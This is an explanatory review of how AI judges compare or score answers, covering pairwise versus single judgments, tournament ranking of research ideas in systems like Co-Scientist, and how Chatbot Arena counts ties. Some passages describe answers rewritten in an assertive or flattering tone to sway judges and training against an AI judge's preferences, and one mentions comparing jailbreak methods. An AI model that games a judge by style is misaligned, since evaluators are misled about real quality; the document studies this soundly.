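The argument is much less convincing for features that work by misleading the reader. People who ask for facts don't want a tone that stops them from noticing mistakes, and they would presumably change their vote if someone pointed the mistakes out. The same goes for the crowdworkers who preferred the longer answers full of major errors. They did prefer one text to the other, but they had apparently not checked whether the advice was true.

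## AI judges shown one answer or two

The tests on essays and translations rarely changed only the format, because the judges or their experience often differed too. AI judges allow a cleaner test because a language model normally keeps no memory between requests. A researcher can have the same model score answer A, score answer B and then compare the two, without any verdict affecting the next.

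AI judges usually do better comparing two answers when the answers are ordinary, but better judging one answer at a time when a researcher has manipulated the style.

### Native-like language, web pages and legal work

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges can tell how close a chatbot's answer comes to what a native speaker would write. The researchers collected 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, with two answers to each prompt. In one prompt, the user asks how to politely request a second helping at a family gathering in a particular country. Native speakers graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked the AI judges' verdicts against these grades.

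Eight judge models then graded the answers in 1,766 of the pairs, using a detailed rubric. In the single format, a judge saw one answer and graded it. In the paired format, it saw both and graded each, but wasn't asked which was better. Both formats therefore called for absolute judgments and differed only in whether the judge could see the other answer. The answer with the higher grade won, and equal grades counted as a tie.

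Every judge did better when shown both answers. GPT-4.1 matched the human preference for 42% of pairs when it saw one answer at a time and 59% when it saw both. With one answer at a time, all eight judges scored between 37% and 45%, not far above the 33% they would get by guessing among win, loss and tie. Showing a judge three graded examples instead of a rival answer hardly helped it choose the right winner. However, the native speakers had also seen both answers at once, so a judge that does the same might agree with them more for that reason alone.

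Web pages showed smaller gains in the same direction. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started from Arena users' requests, such as "build a book review page", each with code from two models. When two experts rejudged 100 of these pairs, their verdicts matched the users' original votes only 53% of the time, counting ties. For a firmer standard, Li and colleagues had a language model write a tree of yes-or-no tests for each request. Experts using these trees agreed with each other about 90% of the time, and their verdicts on 654 pairs served as the reference answers.

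The judges read the code, looked at screenshots if they could process images, and scored each page on points such as functionality and interactivity. All 17 models agreed with the experts more often when scoring the two pages together than when scoring them separately, by 5 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4.1 had the best result with paired pages, at 70.3%, up from 60.9% with single pages. Human judges comparing the pages reached 84.6%.

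The gap between pairwise comparison and scoring was much larger in legal work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used different prompts to have Claude Opus 4.6 write each of 30 legal documents at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. Practising attorneys then scored the documents with rubrics and compared them in pairs. The order from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while the order from the rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the scoring.

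The correlations pool several judgments. For single judgments the difference is smaller, with comparisons favouring the better document 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges. But the result depends on the rubrics used and on how the prompts made some documents worse, which may have left differences that are easy to notice side by side.

### How ties hide differences

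Comparisons also have the simpler advantage of producing fewer ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied systems that write several answers to a prompt and let a judge pick one. The judge, GPT-5, scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers, so similar answers often got the same score and the choice between them was random.

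Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement a judge captures, which he calls recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $Q$ is the average quality of the chosen answers when the judge chooses, when the choice is random, or when the best answer is always chosen. Suppose two answers have qualities of 0.9 and 0.7. Random choice averages 0.8 and perfect choice averages 0.9. A judge that picks the better answer three times in four averages 0.85, halfway between the two, so its recovery is 50%.

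On 7,000 pairs of answers to Arena prompts, scoring each answer separately produced ties 59.8% of the time and recovered 21.1% of the possible gain. When GPT-5 saw both answers and chose A, B or a tie, ties fell to 3.9% and recovery rose to 61.2%. Landesberg treated quality scores already in the dataset as correct and used them to determine the right verdict, so these results depend on the accuracy of those scores. The figures also include 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful.

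When the single scores differed, they favoured the better answer 75% of the time, compared with 81% for the comparisons. Most of the gain from comparisons therefore came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, the single scores tied although the stored scores differed. The comparisons almost always produced a winner for these pairs, and it was the right one 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its single scores did not record.

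Comparing answers in pairs did not reliably help when there were more than two to choose from. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare all six pairs among four answers to each of 40 prompts. Choosing the winners captured 68.6% of the possible gain, while scoring each answer on its own captured 79.8%. With GPT-4.1 mini and 100 prompts, the figures were 12.3% and 26.2%. Comparing pairs also used more than twice as much text, so it cost more.

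These samples are small, and the figures are hard to reconcile with the other results. GPT-5's single scores had recovered only 21% of the gain in Landesberg's main test, which also used four answers per prompt but covered 5,000 prompts. In a larger but incomplete set of comparisons, pairs worked better for choosing among four answers, by 51% to 21%. It is safest not to assume that a result for two answers also holds for four.

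### Planted distractions

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI judges handle answers that differ in ways that shouldn't matter. It used 400 prompts with formatting instructions that a program can check, such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs". GPT-4 wrote answers that followed every instruction, then rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families judged the answers on formatting alone.

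The judges gave equally good answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them one at a time. They called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing the same answers in pairs, even though the prompt allowed ties and told them to ignore length.

A second experiment used more open-ended questions from MT-Bench. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in an assertive, wordy or flattering tone without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The new tone changed about 35% of paired verdicts and 9% of verdicts based on single scores. The three tones had about the same effect.

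A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its verdict, so a low rate of change doesn't by itself make a judge good. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested both formats on pairs in which one answer followed all the instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. Without added assertiveness, both formats identified the better answer. When the worse answer was assertive, the paired verdicts became much less accurate, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions. The single scores stayed about as accurate, so they still reflected real faults.

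*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on ordinary pairs of answers and on pairs designed to mislead the judge. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench, and the right answer was the one people preferred. The 319 misleading pairs came from the LLMBar dataset, where one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer.

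| Judge | Ordinary, single | Ordinary, pairs | Traps, single | Traps, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

All four judges did better on ordinary answers when shown pairs, but worse on traps. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance on the traps. GPT-4o lost only two points, which suggests that stronger judges are harder to distract. Today's models are far stronger than any of these four.

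However, the two halves of the table use different scoring methods, so they are not quite comparable. For the ordinary answers, Jeong and colleagues used the whole-number scores that the judges wrote down, which often tie. For the traps, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which can separate answers that would otherwise tie. The coarser whole-number scale may explain some of the single format's poor results on ordinary answers.

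Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 verdicts in which the judge compared two answers and chose the wrong one. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. At least one of the verdicts is debatable. The task was to write a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence. The judge chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" over a headline that never mentioned the finding directly, and many editors might do the same.

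### Why pairs magnify small differences

These results fit together if seeing a pair makes a judge more sensitive to every difference between the answers, whether or not it matters. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answers A and B both recommend blotting the stain and dabbing it with cold water and washing-up liquid, but A also suggests testing a hidden corner first. This makes A slightly better, so say that A deserves 7.3 out of 10 and B deserves 7.1.

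Now B is rewritten in the voice of an experienced carpet cleaner, and we assume that this tone adds 0.3 to the judge's impression. The table shows the results if the judge rounds single scores to whole numbers but, in a pair, picks the answer that makes the stronger impression.

| Version of answer B | Impression of A | Impression of B | Single scores | Choice in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tone as A | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7 and 7 | A |
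| Assertive | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7 and 7 | B |
| Assertive, and recommends bleach | 7.3 | 3.4 | 7 and 3 | A |

When the two answers match in tone, a judge comparing them detects A's small advantage, which is lost when each answer is scored separately. When B is assertive, the judge wrongly prefers B in the comparison, while rounding the separate scores hides both the effect of tone and the difference in quality. When B recommends bleach, the fault is serious enough that B loses in both formats.

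Rounding is probably not the whole explanation. A second option may also change what AI judges respond to, as it did for the people in Hsee's experiments. For example, an assertive tone might add 0.3 to the score of an answer judged alone and 0.6 to one shown beside a cautious answer.

Comparing pairs should therefore work well when the visible differences between answers mostly reflect quality, as they presumably did for the web pages. It works less well when the answers are about equally good or when someone has written them to please the judge. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, and the models climbed considerably in a ranking based on pairs but moved less in one based on single scores. Developers who use an AI judge's choices as training rewards could unintentionally get the same effect.

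Jeong and colleagues propose combining the formats by having the judge analyse each answer alone, then read both analyses before choosing. This raised accuracy on traps from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o mini, but left GPT-4o almost unchanged at 86%. On ordinary answers, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by three points and GPT-4o's did not fall. The method needs an extra request for each answer, although an evaluator can reuse an analysis when the same answer appears in another pair.

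### Swapping the order

When an AI judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, note that language models often favour the option they see last. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their tests partly because position affected those models so strongly.

The two carpet answers in the same tone, A and B, are worth 7.3 and 7.1. If coming last adds 0.3 to an answer's score, B wins 7.4 to 7.3 when it is last, and A wins 7.6 to 7.1 when it is last. The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and accept a winner only if it wins both times. Here the verdicts conflict, so the result is a tie. If A were worth 8, it would win in either position.

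Some evaluators only randomize the order of the answers, as Whitehouse and colleagues did. Over many comparisons, this stops position from favouring one system, but individual verdicts can still be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and combined the probabilities the judge gave to each answer and to a tie. This keeps some information about how strongly the judge preferred one answer, which a simple count of wins discards.

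Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of verdicts, and using several judges multiplies it again. Braun and Forell had several models judge every pair of texts in both orders and turned the results into Elo ratings. Ten texts make 45 pairs, so five judges would give 450 verdicts. Braun and Forell can require, say, three-quarters of the judges to agree before a text wins, and otherwise record a draw. A stricter threshold makes wins more dependable but produces more draws, which give little information about how the texts rank.

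Swapping the order of the two answers does not correct for the effect of tone, because an assertive answer reads the same in either position. Tripathi and colleagues' 35% figure comes from verdicts that already combined both orders.

A third answer can also change which of two answers a judge prefers. When Tripathi and colleagues had Llama models rank three answers and then replaced one of them, the order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. Even when the models compared only two answers at a time, their choices formed a cycle or otherwise failed to fit any ranking in 8% to 11% of the cases tested.

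### Judges that cannot answer the question

Neither format helps much if the judge doesn't know which answer is correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions. Six models answered the questions, and experts marked each response as correct or incorrect. Five of these models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could solve.

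The table shows how closely GPT-4o agreed with the experts (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) when it had no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or a reference written by a person.

| Reference answer | Pairs, question solved | Pairs, not solved | Single, question solved | Single, not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
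| Written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged pairs decently when it could solve the question and poorly when it couldn't. It judged even worse when its own wrong answer was the reference, because a correct response then looked like a mistake. A human-written reference raised agreement from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it couldn't solve. With good references, even the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without them.

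The higher figures for pairs don't show that pairs are the better format, because the judge could rely on exactly one response in each pair being correct. It had no such clue in the single format. Krumdick and colleagues also make this point. On unsolved questions, the gap between the formats nearly disappeared once GPT-4o had a human reference.

A reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had solved, its expert-checked answers worked nearly as well as human-written references across all five judges (agreement of 0.61 against 0.69). References that people had deliberately made wrong lowered agreement to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when the judges had no reference. Faulty references are also a danger in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied with the maths and reasoning questions, all written by GPT-4, were wrong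 or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Newer judges can solve many more questions, but evaluators also use them to judge newer models on harder questions. Someone still has to check the reference answers for questions near the limit of the judge's ability.

A reference is much less useful when many different answers would be good. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a 2026 paper by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho, tested judges that looked for errors in news summaries. A judge that saw only a correct reference summary did no better than one that saw neither the reference nor the article. Giving the judge the article improved its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors, but adding the reference removed 82% of that improvement. A similar problem can arise with short factual answers, where *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*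 (2026) found that judges given only references give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out.

When work is based on a document, it is better to show the judge that document. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source text found 98% as many errors as they did with all of it.

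## Research ideas ranked by tournament

A judge has no reference answer for a new research idea, because nobody knows yet whether the idea will work. The outcome sometimes becomes known later, when reviewers accept or reject the paper, other researchers cite or ignore it, or the experiment succeeds or fails. A judge can be good at predicting one of these outcomes without being good at predicting the others.

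### How Google's Co-Scientist runs its tournament

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. The agents all run on Google's language model Gemini. A scientist types in a goal, such as finding existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. One agent searches the literature and writes a first batch of hypotheses. Another reviews them for errors and checks whether someone has already published the same idea.

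Hypotheses that pass review enter a tournament with an Elo rating of 1200. To compare two leading hypotheses, the AI judge writes a debate of several turns about which is more novel, more likely to be correct and easier to test, then names a winner. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a shorter comparison. The system prioritises matches between similar hypotheses, as well as matches involving new and highly rated ones.

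Another agent then writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or correcting the top-ranked ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a revised version has to win its own matches. A separate agent summarizes recurring criticisms from the reviews and debates and adds this summary to the other agents' instructions. The cycle repeats until the scientist gets a ranked list. Scientists can add their own hypotheses and reviews during the process.

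Debating seems to make the verdicts more stable. Gottweis and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 2,000 matches. With a simple comparison prompt, the model favoured whichever hypothesis was presented second, but a debate prompt almost eliminated this bias.

Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses for 203 research goals into ten groups by when the system wrote them, and the later groups had higher ratings. So the AI judges usually preferred later hypotheses to earlier ones. But the agents keep receiving summaries of what won and lost, so they could be learning what the judges like as well as how to write better hypotheses, and the ratings don't show how much each contributes to the increase.

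### Checking the ratings against known answers and experts

Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's Elo ratings on questions with known answers. They took questions from the hardest part of GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and gave them to Co-Scientist as if they were research goals. They then grouped its answers by Elo rating into bands 50 points wide. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

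A band could look accurate just because it contained answers to easy questions. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.0 answer each question 32 times to measure its difficulty. They also ranked the answers within each question, and the higher-ranked ones were again more accurate on average.

The evidence that refining the leaders helps is weaker. In a test on 150 GPQA questions, a refined answer ranked first on 134. Those refined answers were correct 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best unrefined answers. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2 to 11 percentage points, so there may have been no gain.

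The GPQA results show that the tournament can pick out correct answers when the right answer is among the options and experts already know it. With new hypotheses, experts may not know which is right, and all of them may be false. The tournament would still produce a winner. Krumdick and colleagues also found that AI judges are much worse at assessing answers to questions they can't solve themselves.

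Gottweis and colleagues also ran a test closer to real research, using 200 findings from recent biology papers that the model could not have seen in training. They blocked the answers from its search results. This test measured the reviewing agent's scores, which are absolute judgments, rather than the Elo ratings. A correct hypothesis scored higher than an incorrect one only about 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding the summaries of past criticisms to the instructions raised this to 60%. On GPQA, the figure was already 63% without the summaries.

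The check against expert opinion was small. Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 research goals, and for 11 of these, the experts who wrote them ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system produced what. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. But random rankings would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals, chance would typically move the average by about 0.34. The experts also gave Co-Scientist the highest scores of the four for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

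Gottweis and colleagues say the experts' preferences appear to match the Elo ratings, but that they need larger studies before drawing reliable conclusions. Even a perfect match would show only that the ratings reflect what experts find promising. It would also only compare whole systems, so it could not show that a hypothesis rated 1500 is better than one rated 1400 from the same system.

### What the laboratory tests can show

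Some of the hypotheses worked in the laboratory. Gottweis and colleagues gave oncologists the 30 top-ranked drug candidates for leukemia, and the oncologists chose five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukemia cells. Experts then chose three more from a list of drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against the disease, and one worked. In a separate project, two of three treatments proposed for liver scarring reduced it in lab-grown liver tissue.

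These results are useful, but they don't test the ranking, because every candidate came from near the top of a list and experts then picked the most plausible. The researchers could have tested the ranking by also trying candidates from the bottom of the list. The tournament would look valuable if one in ten of those worked, but a waste of computing time if half did.

In one case, the top-ranked hypothesis can be checked directly. Microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not yet published it. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their discovery, which is impressive, though it is a single case.

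*CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a similar system for biology, but one that uses ratings only to choose which hypotheses to test. An AI judge compares hypotheses in pairs, and the system tests the top four from each round against patient data to see whether they hold up. The ratings represent only "within-round relative preference for testing priority".

### Peer approval

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, needed to sort ideas from an AI system that wrote 4,000 on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. To build a ranker, they used 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Language models were poor at predicting a paper's review score or acceptance directly, but did better when shown two papers and asked which one the conference had accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right 71.4% of the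 time, working from summaries written like project proposals.

The ranker then ran a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs ideas that have similar numbers of wins and gives the winner of each match a point. After five rounds, the top ten papers had an average score of 6.42 from the conference's reviewers, and the bottom ten had 4.69. The gap is probably slightly inflated, because the researchers tried one to six rounds on the same papers and kept the number that gave the best result.

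The ranker did much worse on ideas that nobody had carried out. Si and colleagues had 79 researchers review ideas written by people and by the AI system, then tested whether the ranker could tell the top quarter from the bottom quarter. It was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human reviewers did little better at predicting one another's opinions, at 56.1%. Reviewers of the ICLR papers, who could see experimental results, reached 71.9%.

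Low agreement between reviewers limits how well any ranker could do on this test, but the ranker also seems to have missed good ideas. One of the researchers chose 49 ideas by hand from the same pool, and only 17 of them were among the 49 the ranker chose. Reviewers gave the hand-picked ideas an average of 5.32 out of 10, compared with 4.83 for the ranker's.

Reviewers' approval of a proposal also depends heavily on how interesting it sounds. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with their scores for excitement, 0.73 with novelty, and only 0.10 with feasibility.

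*LigBench* (2026) rates research ideas against peer-reviewed papers, which give the ratings a fixed reference. An AI judge compares each new idea with related papers from a set of 11,164, drawn from three machine-learning conferences and labeled with the conferences' decisions. The idea's Elo-style score changes after each comparison. A high score means that the judge prefers the idea to papers that reviewers have approved, not that the idea would work.

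Often the only check on a ranking of research ideas is a few researchers' opinions. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare AI-written ideas instead of scoring them, on the grounds that AI judges agree with people more closely when comparing. The judges see each pair in both orders. As a check, two researchers also judged ideas on ten topics. Their agreement with the AI judges can show whether the judges share researchers' preferences, but not whether either group is right about the ideas.

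### Citations and scientific taste

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use "taste" to mean the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, which they measure by citations. They trained language models on 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had many more citations. The models read both titles and abstracts and earned a reward for picking the more cited paper.

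In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper when the pair was shown in both orders. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. On 1,000 pairs, training raised the accuracy of a medium-sized Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6%. The trained model did equally well on papers published in 2025, after the period its training data covered.

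Papers that attract citations also tend to win peer approval. Tong and colleagues trained the model only on citations, but it picked the paper with the better review score in 88.5% of 611 pairs of ICLR submissions, up from 76.8% before training.

Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic. In one case, the model correctly predicted that a paper on an optimization algorithm would get more citations than one on generating training data, partly because optimization algorithms stay in use for longer. That is a sensible prediction about researchers' interests, but it doesn't show whether either method works. Topic can't be the whole explanation, though, because training still improved accuracy by at least eight points when the researchers matched papers closely by topic, or by author and institution.

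Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. The model wrote several follow-up ideas for a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{comparisons won by idea } i}{G-1}$$

Here $G$ is the number of ideas in the group. In a group of five, an idea that beats the other four gets a reward of 1, even if all five are useless.

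Three AI models then judged the results on 200 papers. By majority vote, they preferred the larger trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the trained model still won 73.0% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore came from training against an AI judge, whether or not that judge had learned from citations. The evaluators were also AI models, and as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has carried out any of the ideas.

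### Predicting which idea gives better results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used experimental results rather than opinion to decide which of two methods was better. They collected pairs that researchers had tested against each other in the same paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The better method was the one that won on more of the benchmarks, or standard tests. A judge read descriptions of both methods, with the results removed, and predicted the winner.

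Without special training, GPT-4.1 chose correctly between two research ideas about half the time. Wen and colleagues then trained it on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. Its accuracy reached 77% on 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

For comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each topic. They spent about nine minutes on each judgment.

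| Judge | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote was no more accurate than chance. Wen and colleagues chose the best experts by their results on these same 45 pairs, which probably makes those experts look better than they are. The system still beat them, but by only two pairs, which is too few to show that it is better than a good expert.

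Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time. This agreement was weak, because each expert's own vote helps form the majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. The majority was also wrong about half the time. Experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex method was the worse one.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat a baseline method in 21 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

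Smaller models can learn the task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in language processing. After training, a model with eight billion parameters predicted the better idea in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A model had to choose correctly with the ideas shown in both orders, so random guessing would again score 25%.

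The trained models did much worse outside language processing, on subjects such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Their accuracy there was 29% to 49%, compared with 46% for GPT-5. They seem to have learned a lot about which methods tend to win in one field, but less that carries over to others. In its written reasons, one version also began justifying its choices by calling an idea "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates.

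### How scores changed after researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, examined how judgments of the proposals from the 2024 study changed after the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea, without saying whether a person or an AI system had written it. The researchers ran the experiments and wrote short papers. Reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. The table compares these scores with the ones the same ideas had received as proposals.

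| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The 24 AI ideas scored significantly higher than the 19 human ideas on all four measures when reviewers judged them as proposals. They scored lower on all four as finished projects, though with so few ideas this difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and the difference was statistically significant on every measure. If reviewers were just stricter with finished work, the human ideas' scores would have fallen too, but three of those four barely changed.

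The researchers carrying out the ideas had changed only experimental details, such as datasets and evaluation metrics. Six of the AI proposals had promised studies with human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic tests, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions. A better explanation is that reviewers of a proposal must guess whether the method will work and often assume it will. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and thought it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that almost no one had raised at the proposal stage.

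These were absolute scores, so the study doesn't show how often a pairwise comparison would have picked the wrong idea. But a judge who compares two proposals has no more information about the results than one who scores them separately. In most cases an idea's score as a proposal correlated only weakly with its score as a finished project, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A tournament based on those proposals could have produced a very consistent ranking that barely predicted which projects would turn out well.

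Comparisons also could not have shown that the AI ideas' average overall score fell by about two points, only that the AI ideas declined relative to the human ones.

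## Votes that reject both answers

"Both are bad" is the only one of Chatbot Arena's four buttons that lets voters make an absolute judgment. These votes could reveal a general fall in quality, which choices between two answers cannot. But the ranking has counted them as ties, with half a win for each model.

In ehalit's forum thread *Human level representation?*, someone quoted the site's early Elo code, which gave both kinds of vote a score of 0.5. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored them the same way in *RSI Arena*, where they followed the leaderboard's current method for their own voting site.

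Suppose 1,000 visitors compare models A and B. A gets 120 votes, B gets 80, and 800 visitors reject both. A wins 60% of the decisive votes, which puts it about 70 Elo points ahead. If each rejection counts as half a win, A has 120 + 400 = 520 wins out of 1,000, or 52%, and its lead shrinks to about 14 points:

$$400\log_{10}\frac{520}{480}\approx 14$$

Suppose instead that the 800 visitors thought both answers were excellent and clicked "tie". A still has 520 wins and a lead of 14 points. The ratings are therefore the same whether four visitors in five rejected both answers or thought both were excellent.

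Other scoring rules are possible. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database built from Arena votes, scores a tie as 0.5 but a rejection of both answers as 0, the same as a loss. The table shows A's average score in the example under each rule.

| Rule | 800 visitors reject both | 800 visitors vote "tie" |
|---|---|---|
| Count decisive votes only | 60% | 60% |
| Count both kinds of vote as half a win | 52% | 52% |
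| Count a tie as half a win and a rejection as zero | 12% | 52% |

Only the last rule distinguishes the two cases, but it creates a different ambiguity, because A would also score 12% if it had lost 880 times to a superb rival.

Counting ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each model pulls all the ratings closer together. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that of 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. At those rates, a 70-point lead on decisive votes shrinks to 45 points. Ratings based on decisive votes alone have a 0.999 correlation with ratings that include the half-wins, so the order of the models hardly changes. But shrinking every gap by a third wouldn't lower the correlation, so it can't show that the gaps are right.

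### Draws depend more on the question than on the models

Counting a tie as half a win assumes that the two models are about equally good. That is reasonable in chess, where a draw against a much stronger player is evidence of strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for language models in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using about 160,000 battles from three Arena datasets covering text, web search and images. Draws made up 30% to 40% of each dataset.

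Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order, predicting a win, a loss or a draw from the current ratings before each one and updating the ratings afterwards. They tested four rating systems this way, including Elo and a running version of Bradley–Terry. Then they repeated the process without updating the ratings after draws.

Ignoring draws improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the battles being predicted still included draws. The gains were small, with average relative increases in accuracy of 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the system. For example, Elo's accuracy on the web-search battles rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

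Under a running Elo update, a draw can lower the stronger model's rating even when its answer is correct. With the 32-point steps described earlier, a model rated 200 points above its opponent loses about 8 points for a draw. If the visitor asks for the capital of France and both models say Paris, the stronger model loses those points although no better answer was possible.

To find out what predicts draws, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the questions in 3,000 battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were 4% to 11% less common in the 10% of battles with the widest gaps.

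Tang and colleagues put "tie" and "both are bad" in the same category. Easy questions probably produce ties because both answers are fine, while very hard questions may produce rejections because both fail. Merging the two could hide a strong relationship between difficulty and rejection. The study is good evidence that a draw seldom means equal ability, but it isn't evidence of what a rejection means.

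Statisticians can also give ties a probability of their own instead of splitting them into half-wins. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, adds a number $\lambda$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\lambda\pi_B}$$

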